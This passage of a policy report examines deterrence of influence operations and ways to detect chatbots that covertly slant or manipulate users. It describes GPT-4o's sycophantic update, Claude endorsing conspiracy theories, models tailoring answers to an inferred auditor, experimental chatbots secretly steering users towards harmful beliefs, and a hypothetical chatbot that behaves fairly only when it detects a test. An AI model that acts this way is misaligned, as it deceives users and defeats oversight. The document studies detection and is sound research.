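In the invented example used earlier, the gain was 10 and the penalty 100, so the gain is 0.1 on this scale. Under the attacker's rule, such an actor holds back only if attacking raises its chance of punishment by at least ten percentage points. If it faces a 15 per cent chance of punishment for attacking and an 8 per cent chance for doing nothing, because the defender tends to blame it anyway, it will attack, since the difference is only seven points.

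A defender can make three kinds of mistake. One is a false alarm, in which she perceives an attack that never happened. In August 2018, the Democratic National Committee told the FBI that hackers were trying to get into its voter database, but the Michigan Democratic Party had hired them to run a test. Another is a detection failure, in which she misses a real attack, and this is the mistake most like unnoticed influence. While Stuxnet was wrecking their centrifuges, the Iranians blamed faulty parts, incompetent engineers or domestic saboteurs.

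In a misidentification, the defender blames the wrong attacker. In 1998, someone broke into American military networks through computers in Abu Dhabi. Investigators suspected Iraq, and the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi, but the culprits were three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel.

### How one aggressive attacker protects the rest

Suppose a defender has two suspects, A and B, who get equally many opportunities and leave the same clues, and suppose she never has a false alarm. Each attacks 20 per cent of the time when he has the chance. If she detects an attack and can't tell whose it is, the probability that B did it is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.2), or 0.5. She retaliates against anyone who is at least 0.4 likely to be guilty, so she retaliates against both. (The model allows this. A defender who insisted on a probability above one half could never punish two suspects for the same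 attack.)

Now A becomes more aggressive and attacks 60 per cent of the time. The probability that an unexplained attack is B's falls to 0.2 / (0.6 + 0.2), or 0.25, and the defender stops punishing him. B can now attack without fear of punishment, though he has done nothing to hide himself better. He can raise his rate to almost 40 per cent before she starts to punish him again, and as he does so, the probability that an unexplained attack is A's falls from 0.75 towards 0.6.

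Baliga and colleagues prove in general that if one attacker becomes more aggressive, all of them attack at least as often as before. The attacks don't escalate without limit, because how suspect each attacker is depends on how it compares with the others. If A and B both doubled their rates of attack, each would be as suspect as before.

Attackers can also exploit this by imitating someone else. According to American officials, Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses to disrupt the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics. North Korea was a good choice because it was already notorious for hacking Sony Pictures. In the model, the attackers most likely to be imitated are aggressive ones whose own attacks are easy to detect and identify, because a defender who sees their usual marks is quick to blame them.

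Influence operations probably give attackers the same opportunity to let someone else take the blame. Many Western governments suspect Russia first, so a domestic consultancy or another state that copied a well-known Russian campaign might have little to fear.

### Why more evidence can mean less deterrence

Governments often assume that any improvement in attribution strengthens deterrence. Baliga and colleagues find that some kinds always help and others can backfire.

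| Change in what the defender can see | Effect on attacks | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| She catches attacks she used to miss, and their source is clear | Fewer | The guilty face more punishment and nobody else draws the blame |
| She no longer sees attacks that she would have blamed on the wrong party | Fewer | Misleading cases stop weakening the evidence against others |
| She has fewer false alarms | Fewer | Each remaining alarm is easier to believe |
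| She catches more attacks, with the same mix of clues as before | Fewer | A real attack becomes likelier relative to a false alarm |
| She catches more attacks, but their source is unclear | Possibly more | Unclear cases mix with clear ones and make them doubtful |
| She sharpens evidence that already led her to retaliate | Possibly more | When the sharper clue is missing, she doubts the rest |

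An imaginary example with Iran as the defender shows how catching more attacks can backfire. Iran retaliates only if it is more than three quarters sure who was responsible. At first it misses a third of Israel's attacks, but one pattern of evidence appears only when Saudi Arabia is responsible. Then Iran improves its sensors and catches every Israeli attack, but the newly caught ones show that same pattern. Iran is no longer sure enough that the pattern points to Saudi Arabia, so it stops retaliating when it sees it.

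Saudi Arabia, which used to attack half the time, now attacks at every opportunity. Some of its attacks look Israeli, so the evidence against Israel also becomes too weak for Iran to act on. Iran then never retaliates, and Israel's attack rate rises from 80 per cent to 100.

Better evidence can lead to more attacks even when there is only one suspect. Suppose the United States learns that North Korean hackers sometimes leave a distinctive snippet of code. If it finds the snippet after an attack, it is certain that North Korea was responsible. But if an apparent attack comes from a North Korean server without the snippet, officials reason that a real North Korean attack might well have contained it, and they become less willing to act on the server evidence that used to be enough. In Baliga and colleagues' numerical example, the discovery raises North Korea's rate of attack from a quarter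 of its opportunities to a third.

In the model, giving the defender a harsher punishment option always strengthens deterrence, but giving her a milder one can weaken it. When she is unsure of her evidence, she may use the mild punishment where she would otherwise have used the harsh one.

A defender also does better by committing in advance to punish selectively. In one example, a defender who punished half the time, whether the evidence was weak or strong, switches to punishing three quarters of the time after strong evidence and never after weak evidence, and attacks become rarer. In Kellogg Insight's *How Governments Can Better Defend Themselves Against Cyberattacks* (2018), Baliga advises governments to react very aggressively when the evidence meets a standard of proof, and to consider backing off when it doesn't. Defenders should also direct their threats at the attackers who are easiest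 to deter, who may not be the most aggressive.

### What this implies for influence

Applying Baliga and colleagues' results to propaganda is an inference, because they did not write about it. A tool might flag AI-written propaganda without identifying the sponsor. If the flagged posts contain no clue to the sponsor, the government will punish nobody for them, and deterrence will not change. If the posts look vaguely Russian but come from several countries, they could make officials less confident in attributing the ones that are Russian. The tool would help if the newly found operations were as easy to attribute as the known ones, but operations that only a text detector can find are likely to be harder to attribute.

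Such a tool would also raise false alarms, since many ordinary people write political posts with a chatbot's help. A platform might still use it to remove posts, which is deterrence by denial, and an investigator might use a flag as a starting point. But for punishment, the best evidence reveals the source as well as the activity, as did the internal reports that the operators of Dark Clark typed into ChatGPT.

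The advice to threaten whoever is easiest to deter suggests threatening hired firms. The French advertising agency that Anthropic linked to about 70 fake news sites, for example, is within reach of European courts and presumably wants to keep its other clients. It therefore has much more to lose than a Russian intelligence officer.

With a slanted chatbot, there is usually only one suspect, the company that runs it, so regulators are unlikely to blame the wrong party. The problem is false alarms, in which they mistake an unintended slant for a deliberate one. A better audit could backfire in the same way as the snippet of code. If regulators became good at finding secret instructions to a chatbot, they might excuse slanted answers when they found none, and a company could then deliberately slant its chatbot through training instead.

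### Where the model fits badly

The model's defender may be unsure whether an attack took place and who was behind it, but she has no doubt about whether such an act counts as an attack. She also always wants to punish the culprit once she knows who it is. Baliga and colleagues assume this to separate problems of attribution from the older question of whether a threat of retaliation is credible.

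The model's results on which improvements help apply only once people agree that an act deserves a response, and for influence, reaching that agreement is much of the difficulty. A government, a company and a voter can see the same slanted answer and disagree about whether anyone has done anything wrong. After a foreign campaign, the party it helped may call it free speech, and lawyers may find that no rule forbids it. Even perfect attribution would then lead to no punishment.

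The results also assume that attackers know how good the defender's evidence is. If they don't, better evidence can only help her, because it makes her retaliation more accurate without changing how they behave. Operators of influence campaigns learn something about the evidence against them from AI companies' published reports, but probably not everything.

### Telling deterrence from disruption

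An operator is deterred when he could carry on but decides that it isn't worth the risk. If he loses his servers or accounts but still wants to carry on, he has only been disrupted, and he will be back when he has replaced them. *Can There Be a Deterrent Strategy for Influence Operations?* (Pamment and Agardh-Twetman) proposes a posture made up of resilience, deterrents and countermeasures. Many of the punishments on record are closer to countermeasures than to deterrents.

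The record also makes deterrence look weaker than it is, because an operation cancelled for fear of sanctions leaves no fake website for researchers to find, while one that survives a takedown gives them material for several reports. Nobody has run a fair test, which would need to establish what operators would have done without the punishment.

### Charges and an outage for the Internet Research Agency

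The best-known case is the American response to Russian interference in 2016. The Justice Department charged 25 Russians over the social media disinformation campaign and the hacking of Democratic emails, according to PBS. Russia does not extradite its citizens, so for most of them the penalty was publicity and the risk of arrest if they travelled to a country that would extradite them to the United States.

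Cyber Command, the part of the American military that conducts cyber operations, then targeted the Internet Research Agency directly. The Conversation reports that the agency's staff began receiving warnings by pop-up, text and email in October 2018. On 6 November, the day of the midterm elections, Cyber Command cut off the agency's internet access. One person familiar with the operation said it "basically took the IRA (Internet Research Agency) offline", according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Disrupted Russian Trolls on Day of November Election* (2019).

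Observers disagreed about the purpose of the operation. Nakashima (2019), in *U.S. Cyber Command Operation Disrupted Internet Access of Russian Troll Factory*, described it as a warning that such operations were "not cost-free". An article in Lawfare argued that it was meant to deny the Russians a weapon for a while, not to deter them. The Cipher Brief's *Taking Down Russian Trolls is My Kind of Cyber Attack* took the same view, arguing that sometimes "you just have to stop adversaries from punching you".

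Michael Morell, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought it was probably both. In Axios' *Reading Cyber Command's message to Russia* (2019), he said that an adversary who believes he won't be able to do what he wants may not try. This is an argument about denial, and one day without internet denies little to an organisation that works all year. Ben Buchanan of Georgetown University added that states have no shared understanding of what cyber actions mean, so these actions are more ambiguous than troop movements. The messages to individual employees were probably clearer than the outage, because they showed that the Americans knew who the employees were.

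The agency continued its operations. In 2020 two American officials responsible for countering election threats said that Russia was outsourcing its influence operations and confirmed that the agency had set up an offshoot in Ghana and Nigeria, HSToday reported. Wichita Liberty's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections* adds that the agency, by then under a new name, recruited people in Ghana, Mexico and Nigeria who didn't know who they were working for.

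The move abroad is weak evidence for deterrence. Neither the charges nor the outage stopped the agency from interfering. They may have led it to hide better, but social media companies were also removing its accounts by then, which would have given it the same reason to move. The model's distinction matters here because an operator who responds to punishment by working through Ghanaians to hide its role makes the next attribution harder.

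The most promising sign of restraint is that, according to Wichita Liberty, Russia persistently tried to break into election infrastructure in 2016 but not in 2020. It may have feared the response, found the systems harder to enter, or found that working through people close to American politics served it better. Nothing in the record shows which of these explains the change.

Russia kept changing its methods. In a Council on Foreign Relations article, Jessica Brandt, a former head of the American government's Foreign Malign Influence Center, describes how Russia used an invented writer to place articles in 2016, recruited real freelance journalists in 2020 and secretly paid well-known right-leaning influencers in 2024. In September 2024 the Justice Department indicted two employees of the state broadcaster RT over such payments. Brandt concludes that Russia's goals haven't changed.

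### Doppelganger's seized domains

Doppelganger is a Russian campaign best known for websites that imitate real newspapers. On 4 September 2024 the Justice Department seized more than thirty of its web addresses and attributed them to two Russian organisations, the Social Design Agency and ANO Dialog.

DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) shows how little the seizures slowed the operators. DFRLab, a disinformation research group, found twelve replacement sites, most of which came online within 24 hours. They used the seized sites' names with different endings, such as .cc or .so, and the operators had registered some within seconds of each other. The new sites reused the old ones' Google Analytics accounts, which made the connection easy to prove. A month later, they were still publishing at about the same pace as before.

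Defenders move much more slowly when they have to use ordinary procedures. EU DisinfoLab (2024) describes a fake version of the French newspaper *Le Parisien*'s website. The newspaper filed a complaint four days after someone registered the web address, won the case eight weeks later and received the address two weeks after that. A ten-week procedure is a weak deterrent to an operator who can replace a site in a day.

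The evidence that the seizures didn't deter these operators is fairly strong, since they carried on at once. It is less clear how much the seizures disrupted them. DFRLab counted what the sites published and found no sign of wide sharing on social media, but it couldn't compare readership before and after the seizures. A site that moves to a new address loses its old links and its place in search results, so the seizures may have reduced Doppelganger's readership without reducing its output. DFRLab also found only twelve replacements for more than thirty seized addresses, so either the operators abandoned some sites or DFRLab didn't find all the replacements.

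Doppelganger's operators may not mind the attention. DFRLab describes the campaign as a lightning rod for researchers, journalists and governments while the Kremlin probably attempts more covert operations elsewhere. In the model, an aggressive attacker draws suspicion away from the other attackers. If DFRLab is right, the Kremlin does this for itself by drawing suspicion towards a cheap, replaceable campaign. Punishing Doppelganger might then barely hurt the Kremlin.

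### Sanctions and the platforms that have to apply them

The European Union had already sanctioned the Social Design Agency in July 2023, more than a year before the American seizures, and Britain followed in October 2024. The European sanctions are a better test of deterrence than the seizures, because asset freezes and travel bans don't take down websites. If the agency had stopped, fear of further punishment would have been a plausible reason. But in 2024 it was still running sites aimed at the American election. Its staff live in Russia and work on behalf of the Russian state, so they probably had few assets in Europe to lose. This is weak evidence of how sanctions would affect a contractor in Istanbul or Paris, and any firms that turned down such work after 2023 have had no reason to announce it.

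Sanctions on Russian media also depend on companies to carry them out. EU DisinfoLab's *Disinfo Update* (2026), a newsletter dated 2 December, reports that the French media regulator Arcom had formally ordered Meta, Telegram and X to block sanctioned Russian outlets and individuals in France. The companies had either not answered Arcom's earlier letters or only stopped the accounts from earning money. Until they comply, the sanctions do not disrupt these accounts or give their owners much reason to stop.

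### Account bans by AI companies

OpenAI and Anthropic respond to an influence operation mainly by banning its accounts and publishing what they found. The ban takes away a tool, but publication can damage the operation more because it warns editors, platforms and other AI companies.

Little is known about what operators do after a company bans them, because the company can no longer see their prompts. Some try another company's AI, like the actor that both OpenAI and Anthropic caught. Tisler (2026), in *AI Is Changing Foreign Election Influence*, treats the companies' threat reports as a glimpse of how foreign adversaries are changing their tactics. These reports can show that a banned actor came back, but not how many stayed away.

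The timing of reports doesn't settle the question either. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that Russian accounts had promoted the fake Burke Institute, and in October that it had banned the accounts behind Dark Clark. Dark Clark had already been active in May, so the October ban doesn't show that the August report deterred nobody.

An account ban is also a mild punishment, which, according to the model, may do harm if it replaces a harsher one. A government that hears an AI company has dealt with an operation may feel less pressure to impose sanctions. But many small operations would otherwise get no response at all, and in those cases a ban can only help deterrence. The main drawback of a ban is that investigators lose their best source of information about the operation. A company could learn more about how well its bans work by checking whether an operation's public output falls afterwards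 and for how long.

### The American offices that closed in 2025

American agencies that exposed and punished influence operations lost much of their capacity in late 2024 and 2025. Lawfare reported that Congress let funding lapse in December 2024 for the State Department's Global Engagement Center, which exposed foreign propaganda. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. According to the Daily Herald, the order's stated aims were to free resources and end the risk of "further weaponization and abuses of prosecutorial discretion".

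The same month, the cybersecurity agency CISA put its foreign disinformation staff and ten regional election security advisers on leave, according to Michigan Public (2025). In August the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that other intelligence offices would absorb the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which she accused of politicising intelligence. Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the center the last federal body dedicated to tracking foreign interference, and rejects the accusation because the center had also documented Iran's attempts to damage Donald Trump. The center survived in name because the law forbids closing it formally before 2028.

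These offices mainly detected influence operations, attributed them and warned others about them. In 2024 the Foreign Malign Influence Center publicly attributed a viral video to Russia. The video seemed to show someone destroying postal ballots in Pennsylvania, and the attribution helped officials from both parties debunk it quickly. The FBI task force passed information to state officials and social media companies. The offices did little punishing themselves, and Newsday saw no indication in early 2025 that the Justice Department would stop investigating espionage-related crimes linked to election interference.

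If the model is right, closing them should have encouraged every potential attacker, including those nobody had been watching closely. Lawrence Norden of the Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute in New York, told the *Washington Post* that the closures were "an invitation for more foreign interference". Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, told CNN (2026) that the country was entering the 2026 elections "with our guard down".

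The effects on defence appeared quickly. OPB's *Big changes to the agency charged with securing elections* (2025) found that CISA was largely absent from that November's elections in several states. The Brennan Center reports that the Foreign Malign Influence Center's duties were scattered across different offices. By October 2026, sources were describing weaker cooperation between the federal government, the states and industry, DiMolfetta reports in *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (2026).

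Two weeks earlier, however, the defence secretary had ordered military cyber and intelligence agencies to put election defence first (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Hegseth orders cyber, intelligence agencies to prioritize election defense*). The order, issued five weeks before the vote, may have helped to disrupt operations already under way, but it came late to deter operators who had made their plans months before.

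The effects on attackers are harder to see. The fake video about the Senate candidate James Talarico appeared on 20 October, the day after early voting began in Texas. More than 850,000 people viewed it in its first day, before X suspended the account that posted it. Graphika and other independent researchers traced it to Storm-1516, a group linked to Russia that had made a similar false accusation in 2024 against Tim Walz, then the Democratic candidate for vice president. The group was willing to repeat itself, but its earlier accusation came while the federal offices were still working. Brandt also notes that the group had been "remarkably quiet" before the video, which one would not expect if the closures had encouraged it.

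The loss of a trusted government warning may have weakened deterrence by denial more than deterrence by punishment. Brandt explains that chatbots are most likely to repeat a false story before anyone has published an authoritative rebuttal, and some were still repeating this one almost a day later. A quick official notice like the one about the Pennsylvania ballots might have given them something better to cite.

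The 2026 elections are therefore a poor test of whether the old offices deterred anyone. AI had made operations cheaper over the same two years, so a rise in their number could have come from lower costs as easily as from weaker deterrence. A fall could have come from weaker detection, because the government had cut back the offices responsible for finding them.

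## Which signals could show that hidden influence is taking place?

The offices that the American government cut back in 2025 had looked for foreign campaigns, so they would not have been responsible for catching a company that slanted its own chatbot. Evidence of the slant could still appear in users' ratings and complaints, researchers' tests of the chatbot, and any records the company keeps of conversations. But a signal helps deter hidden influence only if it reaches someone able and willing to act on it.

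### Ratings and complaints

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that many chatbots collect are a poor signal of hidden influence, although they take only a second to give and go straight to the company, which can change the chatbot overnight. They record whether someone liked an answer, and people often like answers that influence them. Companies also train models on these ratings, so a chatbot can learn to influence users because they rate it highly when it does.

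OpenAI had this problem in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, made it flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a training reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

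Before OpenAI released the update, the automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy then, and it sided with the users.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, could see by Sunday that something was wrong, and began a full withdrawal on Monday. User feedback was among the things that alerted it, so ratings can be a useful signal. But a chatbot that flatters everyone is much easier to notice than one that barely mentions a candidate's scandals. OpenAI also admitted that it hadn't announced the update in advance because it expected the change to be fairly subtle. Outsiders who don't know that a chatbot has changed have little reason to check it again.

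In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could leave them with false beliefs, or in which they handed their moral judgements or personal decisions over to the AI.

The ratings depended on whether users saw that anything had gone wrong. Users who had clearly taken on a false belief, such as a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed, still gave above-average ratings. Users who had let Claude make decisions for them, for instance by sending a partner a message it had drafted, often regretted it, and their ratings were well below average. A thumbs-down can therefore reveal influence that people regret, but users are less likely to give one when they still believe the false story.

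Most of these users wanted agreement, and Claude gave it to them. Nobody had set out to steer them, so the study is better evidence about ratings than about deliberate manipulation. People who rate conversations also may not be typical.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, a program companies use in training to predict which replies people will prefer. They used 360 prompts designed to tempt a chatbot into taking over a user's judgement. Choosing the replies that the model scored highest did not much change how often the chatbot did so, which means that training of this kind would not have corrected the problem.

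Written complaints are more useful than ratings because they describe what is wrong. But people also complain about chatbots that aren't slanted, so a company or regulator would have to look for more complaints than usual, and a company that slants its chatbot on purpose has no reason to do that.

### Output audits

An audit can find a slant that nobody has noticed. Velez and colleagues point out that covert persuasion has to appear somewhere in what a chatbot says, so outsiders can give it the same prompts at different times and check whether its answers become more political. Auditors don't need the company's permission, and they can publish their results for regulators, journalists and customers to use.

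Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, ran 7,500 conversations with AI systems from six developers. Each scripted user revealed a randomly assigned political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. On abortion, OpenAI's system agreed with whoever was asking, while Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 per cent of the time and almost never answered anyone else. Testing either system with only one kind of user would not have shown that its responses depended on the user's politics.

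Timoneda also compared two versions of Grok, xAI's chatbot. The newer one had stopped accommodating liberal users on abortion but still accommodated conservatives, while its average position stayed flat. An audit that reported only an average bias score would not have shown the change.

The audit could not show why Grok had changed. The cause might have been training, a standing instruction or a filter that alters answers before users see them, and Timoneda notes that outsiders usually can't tell which. An audit alone is therefore weak grounds for accusing a company of manipulation.

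Auditors can also get misleading results because chatbots adapt their answers to whoever seems to be asking. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, put standard survey questions to six models and varied only how the asker described themselves. With no introduction, the models' answers were closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans on 70 to 77 per cent of the 500 most partisan questions. When the asker claimed to be a conservative Republican, the figure fell to between 14 and 43 per cent. When the asker claimed to be a progressive Democrat, the answers were only slightly more Democratic than with no introduction.

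Törnberg and Schimmel then asked the models who was probably asking these questions. In 94 per cent of cases, the replies named a researcher, a pollster or an academic, often citing the multiple-choice format as the clue. A model's explanation of its answer may not give the real cause, but a standard audit probably still measures, in part, how a chatbot responds to auditors.

A company that wanted to hide a slant could make its chatbot answer fairly whenever the questions looked like a test. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to do something similar in emissions tests. Auditors can make this harder by writing prompts that resemble ordinary use, as Timoneda did, or by asking volunteers to donate real conversations. Donated conversations are harder for a company to anticipate, but the volunteers give up some privacy.

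### Counting conversations or measuring opinions

Investigators could instead ask whether users' opinions are shifting. The stealth experiment on universal basic income provides figures for comparing the two methods.

The chatbot in that experiment raised basic income in about 3.4 per cent of its conversations with the people it was trying to persuade. If an auditor collects *n* such conversations at random, the chance that at least one of them mentions the subject is

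*1 − (1 − 0.034)ⁿ*

If a chatbot brings up basic income in 3.4 per cent of conversations, an auditor who reads 87 conversations has just over a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one mention. One mention is weak evidence of steering, though, because an honest chatbot might also bring up basic income when someone asks about automation. The auditor therefore needs a comparison, such as an earlier version of the same chatbot. If the earlier version raised the subject in 1 per cent of conversations (an invented figure), the auditor would need nearly 600 conversations with each version to tell the two rates apart. This assumes the usual standards for such a test, which are a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm when there is no difference and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real one.

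Under the same standards, a survey that compares the opinions of two groups needs about

*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²*

people in each group, where *d* is the difference between the groups in standard deviations. The open conversation about basic income shifted opinion by 0.36 SD, which about 121 people per group would be enough to detect. Eight weeks of hidden argument shifted it by 0.034 SD, and detecting that would take about 13,600 people per group.

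Better methods reduce the number of people needed to detect a shift. Velez and colleagues used people's earlier answers to remove much of the ordinary variation between them, and got a standard error of 0.018 SD from 2,566 people. Detecting a shift of 0.034 SD four times in five would require a standard error of about 0.012 SD, which their method would reach with roughly 2,800 people per group. Each person would have to use the chatbot for weeks, whereas software could hold 1,200 test conversations in a day.

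A survey also needs a comparison group that the influence hasn't reached. If a company slants its answers for everyone, none of its users can serve as that group. An audit can compare current answers with last year's if somebody saved them.

An audit detects attempts at hidden influence, including those that persuade nobody, while a survey measures their effect. Evidence of an attempt is enough to enforce a rule that forbids secret steering. A court that has to decide how much harm the steering did also needs evidence of the effect, which is much harder to get.

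Audits would find some kinds of steering more easily than this example suggests. Velez and colleagues note that a company pushing users generally to the left or right would have to change its answers on many subjects, which gives auditors more places to look. If the slant appears only when users ask about a particular candidate, auditors can ask about that candidate directly, but they then have the harder task of deciding what a fair answer would be.

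### Warning people during the conversation

Software could also warn users while they are talking to the chatbot. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026) tested an interface that does this. They had 488 people ask a chatbot for advice on a subject such as managing money. The chatbot secretly tried to move them towards a harmful belief, for example by encouraging risky decisions.

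About half of the participants used the DISARM interface. After the chatbot's third reply, DISARM showed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. It then put a tag under any reply that used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Anyone who clicked on the reply saw the manipulative phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it might serve.

On a 100-point scale, people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points towards the harmful belief, while those with it moved 3.3 points, or 78 per cent less. The general warning in Orchinik and Rand's political experiments produced a reduction of about 48 per cent, so specific flags may add something, although the tasks differed a great deal. Smith and colleagues tested all parts of the interface together, and much of the benefit might come from the blunt announcement near the start.

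The tags could identify the tactics only because the chatbot wrote down which tactic it was about to use before each reply, and the interface read this plan. A real manipulator would not provide one. Smith and colleagues also tried to have a language model recognise the tactics from the text alone. The model's agreement with human judges was between 0.01 and 0.11, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The human judges, two of the researchers, reached only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other.

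Even a much better tool would make many false accusations. Suppose it caught 90 per cent of the conversations in which a chatbot steered the user and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest. If a chatbot steered users in 3.4 per cent of 10,000 conversations, the tool would correctly flag 306 and wrongly flag 483, so about three flags in five would be wrong. For a chatbot that never steers, it would raise 500 flags, all of them wrong. An individual user could therefore learn little from a flag, but an auditor comparing the two chatbots could easily tell 789 flags from 500, so the tool might still be useful in an audit.

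The user receives this signal and may keep it to herself. People with DISARM carried on with the conversation in 40.5 per cent of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5 per cent. Smith and colleagues also worry that such an interface could become a "protective honeypot", which reassures people that it is safe to keep talking to a manipulative system when they would do better to leave.

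It is also unclear who would supply the tool. A company that manipulates its users won't warn them about it. An independent developer could offer the warnings as a browser extension, but it would have to read everything the user discusses with her chatbot, including her health and money.

### Predicting whose beliefs will change

Manipulative language may also be a poor signal of hidden influence, because a reply can use manipulative techniques without persuading anyone. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues, 2026), 1,035 people in the United States and Britain asked an AI assistant for everyday advice. When the assistant had a harmful hidden aim, people moved about 10 points towards it on a 100-point scale. When the hidden aim was benign, they hardly moved. Shen and colleagues found that existing methods for detecting manipulation did not track these changes well.

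Four language models read each conversation and predicted how far the person's belief would change. Their predictions had correlations of 0.38 to 0.46 with the actual change, so the best model accounted for about a fifth of the variation. Its predictions were wrong by about 14 points on average, which is too inaccurate to tell any particular user that she has been influenced.

A company or auditor might still use such predictions to compare thousands of conversations from two versions of a chatbot. It would have to calibrate them first, because the models' average predictions also differed. The true average change was 3.3 points, while GPT-4o predicted 2.0 and Llama 3.1 predicted 6.1.

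The researchers also told these models which belief to look at and what the person thought at the start, information that someone searching for an unknown slant wouldn't have. The predictions don't distinguish manipulation from good advice. A chatbot that talks someone out of a bad investment changes their beliefs too, so a company that tried to minimise predicted belief change might end up with a chatbot that never corrects anyone.

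### Company logs and outside assessors

The company that runs a chatbot can see far more than any auditor. Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. One model removed clearly irrelevant conversations, and a stronger one graded the rest. Software then grouped summaries of similar conversations, so the researchers could study the patterns without reading users' messages.

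Researchers found a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. An auditor would need to read around 3,900 random conversations to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one. At the same rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily.

Logs have gaps as well. Sharma and colleagues looked at each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow what happened to a person over several months. Anthropic keeps Claude's ordinary logs for a limited time, so to study the trend over a year, the researchers had to use rated conversations, which are kept for longer. Deleting old conversations protects users' privacy, but it also destroys evidence of slow influence. The rated conversations did show a rise in disempowering patterns during 2025, but the researchers could not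 say whether the models, the users or the choice of what to rate had changed.

Anthropic allowed the publication of unflattering figures about Claude, but a company with a slant to hide could leave its logs unexamined.

An outside assessor with access to a company's systems could read its chatbot's standing instructions and training records to find out whether someone had ordered a change like the one in Grok. But a company that admits assessors voluntarily can decide what they see and what they may publish. A chatbot's slant can also come from its training, so an assessor who found no secret instruction could not conclude that the chatbot was unbiased.

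If assessors could run the same questions through the chatbot with and without its standing instructions, they could separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of training, which an outside audit can't do.

### Telling people afterwards

A company or regulator that discovers hidden influence late can still tell the people exposed to it. European data protection law already requires companies to tell people about data breaches that put them at high risk. A company could similarly notify users that its chatbot gave slanted answers about a candidate between March and June. Users could then reconsider those answers or complain.

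Notices of this kind would probably change few decisions, because most of the shoppers who had kept a sponsored book still kept it after learning the truth. The stronger argument for notices is that they would lead to complaints, as happened when the Reddit experiment became public. A company that expected all its users to hear about a slant would have more to lose by introducing one.

Hidden influence might also reduce trust in honest companies. At the end of the DISARM experiment, the researchers told participants what the chatbot had been trying to do. Participants' trust in AI assistants in general fell, whether or not they had seen warnings. The experiment can't separate the effect of this disclosure from the effect of having just talked to a manipulative chatbot.

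A notice also depends on somebody having found the influence and kept records of who saw it. A regulator would look partisan if it announced a slant a week before an election, but waiting until afterwards would be too late to help voters.

### What European law requires

European law requires one kind of signal, a label saying that content came from an AI system. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Kovalchuk (2026) summarises its main duties in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?* Companies must make sure people know when they are talking to an AI system, and must mark AI-generated content in a form that software can read. Organisations that use AI to publish deepfakes, or certain texts on matters of public interest, must disclose this.

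The law firm Cooley says an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July. The law gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output, according to another law firm, Lewis Silkin (2026). That deadline has also passed. Companies that break the rules of Article 50 can be fined up to €15 million or 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Content that a company generated and published before the rules applied needs no label.

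The marks could help a platform or an investigator find batches of AI-written posts, but they do little about the influence itself, because such labels barely weaken persuasion. An operator in Moscow who runs an open-weight model can also leave the marks out. Kovalchuk thinks the rules can improve transparency and accountability but can't by themselves deal with the broader threats to European democracies.

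Article 5(1)(a) bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Breaches of Article 5 carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

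The article can apply even if the victim noticed nothing, so it is better suited to hidden influence than the international rule against coercion. It also covers systems that distort behaviour even if that was not their objective, although a company might still use the word "purposefully" to argue that a slant was an accident.

Proof would be the main difficulty. An audit could show that a chatbot favoured one candidate, and a very large survey might show that it moved the average voter slightly, but neither could show that a particular voter would have chosen differently without the chatbot. Lawyers could also dispute whether a changed vote is a significant harm. The ban therefore looks more useful against a chatbot that talks people into ruinous investments than against one that shifts an election result by a percentage point.

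### What the companies have promised to check

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires signatories that develop the most capable models to assess four risks before harm occurs: harmful manipulation, cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or powerful decision-makers, and mentions people who can't reasonably detect the influence.

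Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The framework sets a threshold for models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically and substantially in high-stakes situations, with severe harm as a result. Reaching the threshold is supposed to trigger further safeguards.

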